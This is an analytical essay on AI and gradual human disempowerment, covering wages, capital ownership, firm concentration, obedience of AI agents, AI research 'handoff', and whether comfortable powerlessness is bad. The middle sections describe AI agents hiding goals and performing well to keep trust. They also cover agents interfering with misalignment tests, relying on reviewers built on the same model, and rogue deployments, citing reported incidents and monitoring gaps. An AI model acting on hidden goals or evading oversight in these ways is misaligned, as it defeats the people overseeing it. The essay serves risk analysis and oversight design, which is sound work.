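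In this model, wages end up higher on average than before AI could do everything, because computing power is costly and each worker saves some of it. But they stop rising with the economy. In the long run, labour's share of GDP is at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power needed to do everything that people can do and *Q* is the computing power of all the machines. If *Q* equals *H*, workers get at most half of all income. Once *Q* is 16 times *H*, they get at most about 6%, and their share keeps falling towards zero as *Q* grows.

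Restrepo's figures suggest this point could be some way off. He puts the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job, and labour's share would then fall much sooner.

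The result depends on AI being able to do every essential job. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), output is *A* × *C*<sup>1−β</sup> × *P*<sup>β</sup>, where *C* is mental work, *P* is physical work, *A* is the general level of productivity and β is a number between 0 and 1. If machines can never do some essential physical job, labour's share settles at β. With β at 0.2, workers would always get 20% of GDP, however many computers there were. The two models therefore differ mainly in what they assume about robots, and progress in robotics will be better evidence about labour's share than progress in chatbots.

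Workers also fare better in Restrepo's model than in the one by Kulveit and colleagues, where wages rise and then collapse. But in both models, nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the machines.

### Who owns the machines

How much this matters to a household depends on what it owns. For example, an economy might have 100 households that earn equal wages and have a combined income of $10 million a year. All the households could own equal shares of the capital, meaning the companies, machines and land (wide ownership), or five households could own all of it (narrow ownership).

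| Yearly income per household | Labour gets 60% of $10 million | Labour gets 6% of $10 million | Labour gets 6% of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ownership: every household | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Narrow ownership: each of the 95 without capital | $60,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Narrow ownership: each of the 5 owners | $860,000 | $1,886,000 | $18,860,000 |

Under wide ownership, the fall in labour's share changes no one's income. Under narrow ownership, 95 households lose nine-tenths of their income unless the economy grows. If it grows tenfold, as in the last column, they earn exactly what they did before, which is roughly what Restrepo's model predicts for wages. They can still buy as much bread, but their share of total income falls from 57% to under 6%, so the owners will outbid them for any land that both want.

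Taxes could close the gap. In the middle column, a tax of about 55% on income from capital would bring the 95 households back to $60,000. In the last column, a 10% tax shared equally among all 100 households would more than double the income of the 95. There would be enough money, so the difficulty is political. In the middle column, each of the 95 households would get $54,000 of its $60,000 from the government and would have little economic power to resist a cut. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income raises living standards but leaves companies' incentive to automate unchanged.

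Real ownership lies between the two cases, since many people have a pension or a house but few could live on what they own. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people who have little savings when AI takes over most jobs would be unable to support themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do all the work people do.) They expect that a larger share of income going to capital would tend to greatly increase inequality, even if many well-paid jobs survived.

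Wide ownership may not last either. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that the need for workers has so far limited how rich the owners of capital could get. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lose value and wages rise. If machines can do the work too, an owner can keep adding capital without running short of labor. Suppose two families start equally rich and both earn 10% a year on their capital, but one reinvests nine-tenths of that income and the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first family is about 6.5 times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality, and they see no obvious solution.

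Income might not depend on ownership. *All Watched Over* (2026) cites a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems aligned with human values might decide how to distribute resources to people, though he stressed his uncertainty. This could give all 100 households in the example a good income. But they would then rely on the AI systems' values for their living, whereas today they can rely on a wage or on property that courts protect.

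### One-person companies and giant ones

In September, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Roger Myerson (2026) argued in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could lead to larger organizations that fewer people direct. This would be the opposite of the way out that one-person companies seem to offer, in which anyone with a good idea could become an owner.

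Myerson starts from a division that the covid-19 pandemic made visible. "Networkers" could work from home because their job was to receive, process and send information. "Caretakers", such as nurses, had to be there in person. Motors once replaced the muscles of caretakers, while the telegraph and telephone made networkers more useful. The literate middle class grew, which he thinks may have helped democracy spread. AI threatens to reverse this change, since in principle it can learn any job that people do entirely through the internet. Administering a large corporation then becomes cheap, and the corporation can grow without hiring more managers.

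Both predictions could come true, because they are about different numbers. Suppose 1,000 companies each have 200 managers, so 200,000 people have some say in how the economy runs. If every company replaces all but one of its managers with AI, only 1,000 people still have a say. If the other 199,000 start successful one-person companies, the total returns to 200,000. Masad's forecast of a great many new companies is closer to the second outcome. Researchers could distinguish the two outcomes by tracking the number of companies and their shares of each market, but not by headcount per company, which would be the same in both.

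Small companies could also be less independent than they look. Most of the 200,000 owners would probably rent their AI from a handful of laboratories, which could raise the price or change how the models behave. An owner with employees can keep operating for a while when a supplier fails, but one whose whole staff is rented software may have to accept whatever terms the laboratory offers.

Power could become concentrated in this way without anyone trying to seize it. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought says that rising inequality and a weaker public understanding of events could be as dangerous as an AI-enabled coup. Myerson would tax AI early to pay for people's education. He reasons that if employers pay less for human intelligence, people will have less reason to develop it. Such a tax would also be easier to pass while most voters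 still earn their living from work and the owners of AI are not yet much richer than everyone else.

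## Whether the AI systems keep following instructions

Most reassuring arguments about an automated economy assume that AI systems do what their owners ask. In Davidson's argument, leaders keep their power because their AI advisers tell them the truth, and in Christiano's, shareholders collect their dividends because the companies obey them. The corporate roadmaps make much the same assumption, usually implicitly. People who write takeover scenarios think it could fail without anyone noticing.

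### Three positions on obedience

If an insurer's claims agent started paying claims that it should refuse, a vendor would treat this as a fault, or as a security breach if an outsider had tricked the agent. Replit sets boundaries for its agents, McKinsey adds agents that check other agents, and staff repair what still goes wrong. On this view, misbehaviour can be expensive, but the agent isn't trying to cause harm, and the damage helps people find the fault.

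In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the agent could settle every claim exactly as the insurer wants, and people could still lose influence because the insurer, its bank and the government no longer need them.

A takeover requires an AI system that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it and hides this from the people who could stop it. In *AI 2027* and the second part of Christiano's post, such systems do excellent work for as long as they depend on people's trust. A hidden goal may therefore improve results for years, unlike a fault, which tends to make them worse.

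The insurer could complete all three of Microsoft's phases whether its agents had occasional faults, always obeyed or were waiting for a better opportunity. In each case, customers would get their money quickly and the dashboard would look healthy. The phases describe who does the work, so reaching the last one is no evidence of why the agents do it well.

The remedies differ. The insurer can repair a fault in its agents once it finds one. If the agents obey and people lose influence anyway, any remedy has to come from laws, taxes or ownership, because the agents have no fault to repair. If an agent hides its goal, correcting the bad behaviour people catch may only teach it to behave well where people look.

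### How delegation could prepare a takeover

Handing work to an agent can remove obstacles for one that already has a hidden goal, though it doesn't create that goal. An agent that only drafts letters can do little harm, but settling claims requires access to medical records and the company's bank account. As claims handlers leave, fewer people know what an ordinary week of payments looks like. Other AI systems take over the reviewing, and if they run on the same model as the claims agent, they may share its goal and its blind spots. By then, switching the agents off would leave thousands of customers without payments, so managers would want strong evidence before doing so.

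Suppose there is a 2% chance that a widely used AI system has a hidden goal. While people still do most of the work, there might be a 10% chance that such a system could act on its goal without anyone stopping it, which makes the overall chance 0.2%. If delegating more work to AI raises that 10% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1%. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates how companies could make a takeover five times as likely without making any system less obedient. Someone who thinks the chance of a hidden goal is close to zero, as many vendors presumably do, has little reason to worry about whether people could stop a system that had one.

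Companies can also keep many of the obstacles. The insurer could give each agent only the access its task requires and choose reviewers built on a different model. An AI system that controlled one insurer would still be far from controlling a country. The danger is greater if thousands of companies rent the same few models, since a hidden goal in one model would be present at every company that used it.

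Delegation changes only the second figure in most companies, but in an AI laboratory it could also change the first, because the agents there help build the next AI system.

### Handing over AI research

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examine this case in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They define "handoff" as the continuing transfer of all AI research and development to agents inside the companies that build AI. It will be complete when agents develop their own successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". The agents must have both the ability and the authority to do this, so the handoff would be incomplete at a laboratory whose AI could do everything if people still approved each new model.

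They divide the transfer into three parts. Agents first take over research tasks such as writing code and preparing training data, then the review of other agents' work. Finally, they take over decisions, including what to study and whether to approve steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

The central argument is that no laboratory can yet guarantee that its agents are aligned with its intentions, but all are giving agents more of their research. A laboratory may unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent. That agent could influence how the laboratory trains the next model, or interfere with the tests meant to reveal misalignment. The next model would then be misaligned too, and more capable. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

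They also argue that the transfer weakens the oversight that could break the cycle. AI systems filter what human reviewers see, and the amount of work pushes people towards approving it unread. In research, people who choose the questions know what an agent is trying to do, even if they can't follow how it does it. Once agents choose the questions too, people may lose track of the aims.

None of this requires AI research to speed up dramatically, although Pistillo and colleagues think such a speedup would make things worse because people would have less time to react.

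### Why laboratories keep going

Competition pushes laboratories towards handoff, and so does the effect described by Amdahl's Law. Once machines do most of a process quickly, the remaining slow steps determine its speed. The last human step is therefore the most tempting to remove, because removing it gives the largest proportional speedup. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, so a 100-minute session would have 80 minutes of waiting and 20 of work. Halving the wait cuts the session to 60 minutes, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other 40 minutes of waiting cuts it to 20 minutes, making it three times as fast again.

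The example overstates how much waiting delays the laboratory's research, because the researcher may be guiding several other agents while one session waits. But it helps explain why a laboratory that sincerely meant to stop at some point might find it harder to stop as that point approached.

### How far the handover has gone

Laboratories choose what to publish about this, and each uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues gather the main figures:

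| Part of the work | What the laboratories report | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out research | Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic adds and led 26% of its research and development in August 2026; OpenAI's researchers use 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday | Supervise, correct and approve |
| Reviewing | Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week | Read about 50 of them a week |
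| Deciding | In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment | Set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps |

The share rose from under 1% in February to 26%, by Anthropic's own estimate, which relies on ratings from its own models. Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general request, even if people supervise it, change its course and approve the result. Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research Anthropic measured, according to the company.

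The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* takes the 26% to mean that laboratories are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and release, which goes further than this evidence allows. The body of the report says that people, usually senior officers and safety committees, still make those decisions, and that decision-making has been handed over least. That account is better supported, though it still describes a laboratory in which people approve the results of research they did not carry out.

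The figures for human review are more worrying. Anthropic says that its monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read about one in one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors send people between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its internal coding agents' work. These fractions show that human review now depends almost entirely on AI systems choosing the right cases. They don't prove that review is failing, because most of the records are surely harmless and people read the ones that look worst.

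In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading laboratories expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. Altman's dates fit this, but his targets concern what AI will be able to do, and OpenAI could meet both while still requiring a person to approve every new model.

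Outside tests suggest that AI systems were close to having this ability by the middle of the year but did not fully have it. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on, and setting a direction requires that kind of judgement. The software tasks were too easy to show the limit of what the model could do, so METR's conclusion was partly a guess.

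By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in mid-July. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

### What outsiders could measure

Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a minimum standard for what laboratories disclose about handoff, and they want independent assessors to check those disclosures. They do not ask laboratories to stop.

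Their first measure resembles planting wrong refusals in the refund supervisor's queue. An AI laboratory would place deliberate flaws in its agents' work and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers behind them. American airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must test samples whose results the examiners already know. AI laboratories have tested their monitors this way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers.

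The second measure is time. In a case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent 2.5 hours after that, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do. Thousands of warnings at once would make the delay much longer. At 50 records a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

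Each laboratory would publish a list of decisions it will never hand over to AI agents, such as releasing a model or weakening the monitoring, and report any case in which an agent made one anyway. It would also give deliberately bad proposals to the people who approve these decisions and report how many they rejected. Pistillo and colleagues mention a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the figure can't show how much the agent swayed them. A laboratory could include a comparison group without the agent in its own test.

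Under two further measures, laboratories would report how much computing power agents can use without permission and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. An average across all projects can hide such a line of research. If AI leads 26% of a laboratory's work, it might lead about a quarter of every project, or a few projects might have almost no human involvement while the others have plenty. In the second case, a misalignment cycle could start long before the average looked alarming.

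These tests are good for checking whether oversight is real but weaker for detecting hidden goals because, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The tests also wouldn't slow the transfer by themselves, and competition would probably shorten the lists of reserved decisions unless those lists were set by law.

Voluntary disclosure has already proved limited. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and withholding the details may even be good for safety, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says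 had several plausible interpretations.

### The evidence on hidden goals

This matters more if AI systems develop goals that they hide. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger of this kind. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

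In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

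The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but, to its credit, removed nothing. The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, and the roadmaps depend on models improving. The risk would stay low for much longer if it were low because the model reliably followed instructions.

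An earlier METR exercise covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), these agents plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, meaning agents that run without the company's permission. Being able to start a rogue deployment falls far short of being able to keep it running while the company tries to shut it down.

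Real incidents are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security tests built by one partner. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

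The cases look more like the vendor's leaking pipe than like a takeover, since people made the mistake that exposed real systems, and the events can be explained without assuming that a model had a goal of its own. But the fourth case dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A hidden goal in a model would presumably be at least as hard to find.

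Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. No human team could have read that many, so this is good evidence that AI review makes some kinds of oversight possible for the first time. The search also relied on Claude to report on other Claude models. If the reviewer shared a hidden goal with the models it reviewed, the search could have missed serious cases and still looked just as thorough.

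Direct tests for misalignment don't settle the question either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish the models companies use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence about a model's goals, though the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces misaligned models. The takeover scenarios' first requirement, that a system has a lasting goal of its own, remains unproven. Their second requirement, that such a goal could escape notice, looks increasingly plausible.

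### What the industry replies

The most developed reply comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) proposes that companies treat AI models like powerful employees who could damage the business from within. His reason is that anyone with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, not that models are "necessarily malicious". Companies have dealt with this risk for decades by checking identities, limiting access and keeping records.

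He would put the controls outside the model, where it can't change them. Every meaningful action would leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, no model would verify its own work, and an authorized person could always stop a model in the middle of a task. He also warns against relying on models to watch one another, which can produce "nested black boxes". This advice is hard to reconcile with the last phase of his company's roadmap, in which agents evaluate one another and decide when to consult a person.

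Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares an AI model to a brilliant analyst, who doesn't get signing rights over a bank's treasury account just for being brilliant. He adds that this is no reason to adopt AI more slowly. The advice also suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing access and keeping records.

The comparison with employees works well for an agent that makes mistakes or that an outsider has tricked, but less well once agents do most of a company's work. A bank can suspend a dishonest trader because honest colleagues notice something odd and can take over the trader's work. If four-fifths of the bank's work runs on one model, a suspect agent runs on the same model as most of its colleagues. Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model would help, provided the models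 didn't share the same flaw.

Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide them from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it.

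Microsoft's code includes a rule about accepting shutdown. Such a rule makes sense only if a model might otherwise put its task ahead of the people in charge, so Microsoft accepts more of the takeover premise than its roadmap suggests. But the code works only if training makes the model follow it. Christiano worries that training could instead produce a model that only appears to follow it, and Microsoft couldn't find out which kind of model it had by writing a better code.

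Nadella's proposal covers part of that gap. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and tells companies to assume that a model is compromised from the start. A company that took this literally would be prepared for a model with hidden goals as well as a faulty one, at least while its controls were stronger than the model. He doesn't discuss the later part of a takeover scenario, in which people could still press the emergency brake but doing so would cause too much harm, or in which models at many companies act together.

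He does say that more advanced models will need more advanced containment, which the industry has yet to standardize. But he doesn't say what a company should do if it can't contain a model that its rivals already use, which is where he would be most likely to disagree with the takeover scenarios. His principles imply that the company should wait, while Microsoft's roadmap warns that "the real risk here is inaction".

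## Whether losing influence is bad if people are well off

Most of the dispute so far has been about what will happen. Part of it is about whether it would be bad at all if people lived comfortably but no longer had much influence. One way to isolate that question is to assume this outcome, so that neither side can reply that things will turn out differently.

### A rich country where votes change nothing

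Imagine a country of 10 million people where AI-run companies supply food, housing and medicine so cheaply that nobody goes without. Every adult owns an equal share in the companies, which pays $100,000 a year, and can vote at shareholder meetings as well as in elections. Neither vote changes what the companies do. Last year four-fifths of voters wanted to keep data centres off a stretch of coast, and the companies built them there anyway. No AI system seized power, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, as Kulveit and colleagues think politicians may come to do, and nobody else understands the rules well enough to object. For the purposes of the example, people who think this loss of influence is bad and people who don't must also accept that the comfort will last.

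This country is a success by the measures vendors publish, such as output and profit, but it doesn't match their roadmaps because its people don't set the goals. A vendor would probably reply that such a country will never exist, but the example assumes that it does. The vendor then has to explain why people should set the goals, which the roadmaps don't do. If the reason is that people choose better goals than AI systems do, it no longer applies once AI systems choose well. If the reason is that people ought to choose even when an AI system would choose better, the vendor has much the same objection to this country as some risk researchers.

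A risk researcher could be content to live in this country and still fear Critch's production web and the main version of *AI 2027*, because both end with nearly everyone dead.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues do object to it. The country is a case of what they call relative disempowerment, as opposed to the absolute kind, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They apply both ideas to culture and government as well as the economy:

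| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but most activity serves AI operations | People can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art thrives, but AI systems make most of what people read and watch | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| Government | Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but votes don't steer decisions | The state treats people as a nuisance, and they struggle to keep basic freedoms |

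Wealth alone doesn't protect people from everything in the right-hand column, because a rich state could feed its citizens well and still imprison anyone who complains.

Kulveit and colleagues call even relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. They mean a loss compared with what people could have had, not with what they have today. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold and people receive 2% of it. Their combined income is twice that of the entire old economy, but the other 98% goes into calculations that nobody understands, for purposes that nobody chose. People might have spent it on curing diseases, or decided to build much less and leave the land wild.

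The size of this loss depends on what people would have done with the rest. Someone who thinks twice today's income is plenty for a good life would consider the loss small. It would also be smaller if the AI systems were conscious and benefited from the calculations, though people would still have had no say in it.

On culture, Kulveit and colleagues are more hesitant. They say that living among AI-made news, entertainment and companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would find it harder to keep harmful ideas and habits in check.

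### Why it might not be bad

People often give up control willingly because they care more about the result than about who produces it. Savers let fund managers vote on their behalf, and airline passengers leave the flying to the pilot. Millions of people have moved to Gulf states for better pay, even though they will probably never be able to vote there.

But a saver can switch funds and a migrant can usually go home, while the citizens of the imagined country can't take back what they handed over, and neither can their children, who never agreed to it. The examples of the saver and the migrant are good evidence that people don't want to make every decision themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would hand decisions over with no way to take them back.

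Having a say in companies may also matter less than having a say in one's own life. In any country of 10 million people, a single vote almost never decides an election. The citizens of the imagined country can still choose whom to marry, where to live and how to spend their days. With $100,000 a year and no need to work, they have more freedom in these choices than most people do now.

Work might also become more satisfying for those who still want it. Masad, Replit's chief executive, writes that work there has become less repetitive and more creative, and that people have more freedom to shape it and see more of their ideas become real. His staff might hesitate to tell him if they felt replaced. Even if his account is accurate, much of what he lists is a kind of influence. Replit's staff feel "promoted" partly because they decide what to build, so people who decided nothing might not feel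 the same.

The value of freedom may also depend on culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that for most of history, many cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, and someone raised in the imagined country might too. But a community can want to run its own affairs without valuing individual freedom. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little power in the states around them. Many of these peoples have campaigned for self-government, which suggests a thriving culture wasn't enough for them. Poverty and broken treaties gave them other reasons to campaign, so the comparison doesn't show what a comfortable people would want.

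### Why it might be bad even if the comfort lasts

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives without answering to them, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but he is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill. In the imagined country, people have homes because the companies keep supplying them, and they could do nothing if the companies stopped.

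Pettit's view applies even when people like the results. Suppose there is no quarrel over the coast and the citizens like everything the companies do. A neighbouring country has the same companies building the same things, but there they would stop if the citizens voted against them, which never happens. On Pettit's view, the neighbours are freer. Someone who cares only about daily life would see no important difference, because every meal, house and data centre is the same in both countries. More evidence couldn't settle this disagreement, because both people already know all the facts.

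Pettit's argument applies only if people have a master, however. A drought can ruin a farmer, but it doesn't dominate him in Pettit's sense, because nobody controls it. An economy that nobody directs might be more like a drought than a master. Pettit could reply that a company can hold power over people just as a person can. That reply works well if one company could cut off the citizens' supplies, but less well if they have thousands of suppliers and none could cut them off alone.

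Another objection is that steering one's own life is part of living well. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop their judgement by making choices, and that those who let the world choose their plan of life need only the ability to imitate. A woman whose parents choose her career and her husband has lost something, even if both suit her. In the imagined country, Mill's argument applies to company decisions that shape people's lives, such as those that determine which towns grow and what children learn, but it gives people little reason to mind who sets the price of steel.

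### When the objection is a prediction

Many people who dislike the imagined country probably doubt that its comfort would last, as Kulveit and colleagues do. Because that doubt is a prediction, someone who valued only comfort could share it, and would want effective votes as insurance against losing that comfort.

How much the insurance is worth depends on the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the companies stop serving people. If nobody can correct them, the comfort has about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years. If people could immediately reverse nine out of ten of these failures, the yearly risk would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of lasting 50 years would rise to about 95%. Two people who both care only about comfort could disagree strongly about the country if one put the yearly risk at 1% and the other at one in a million. Past experience is a poor guide to this risk because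 no economy has run without human work.

How much the citizens' own opinion should count also depends on the facts. If 95% of them said they were happy, that would normally count strongly in the country's favour. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and AI systems would make most of this country's culture. The citizens might be happy because their lives are good, or because years of reading and watching that culture have taught them not to want a say.

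### How experts rank the loss of human agency

Saeri and colleagues compared companies' disclosures with ratings from 272 experts in 37 countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gathered the ratings for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

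Loss of human agency ranked outside the five risks with the highest expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. It was also outside the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%. On average, though, the experts gave even the lower-ranked of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

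The ranking is weak evidence about whether the imagined country would be a bad place to live. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but did not include loss of influence itself. The imagined country still holds elections, so experts could disagree about whether its democracy had collapsed. Five years is also a short time for a slow change. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture security disasters than gradual social ones.

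Some of the experts described their concerns in written comments. One cited financial losses from uses of AI that erode people's agency, and assigned a 10% chance to catastrophe because of dangers such as gradual disempowerment. Another cited suicides linked to using AI as a therapist or companion. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of AI agents that nobody could safely switch off. Most of these fears are about the results of losing control, and the imagined country excludes those results.

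The experts were more concerned about power centralization, which they gave an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes new precautions. In practice, power centralization and loss of influence may often occur together, since the influence most people lose could pass to a few owners. But the imagined country has equal shareholdings and no ruling few, so someone who mainly objects to unequal power might not mind living there.

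Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* covers a different group of more than 300 experts, who expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on people's sense of agency by 2035. However, people can feel a sense of agency without having any influence. The citizens of the imagined country, for example, might enjoy their elections and feel fully in charge.

AI experts have no special authority on which lives are worth living, so the public's view matters at least as much as theirs. A survey could describe the two neighbouring countries, which differ only in whether votes count, and ask people how much income they would give up to live in the one where they do. Someone who would give up nothing values that influence only for what it brings. But it would be hard to convince people that their comfort was equally secure in both countries, and those who doubted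 it might give up income to protect their comfort rather than to have influence for its own sake.
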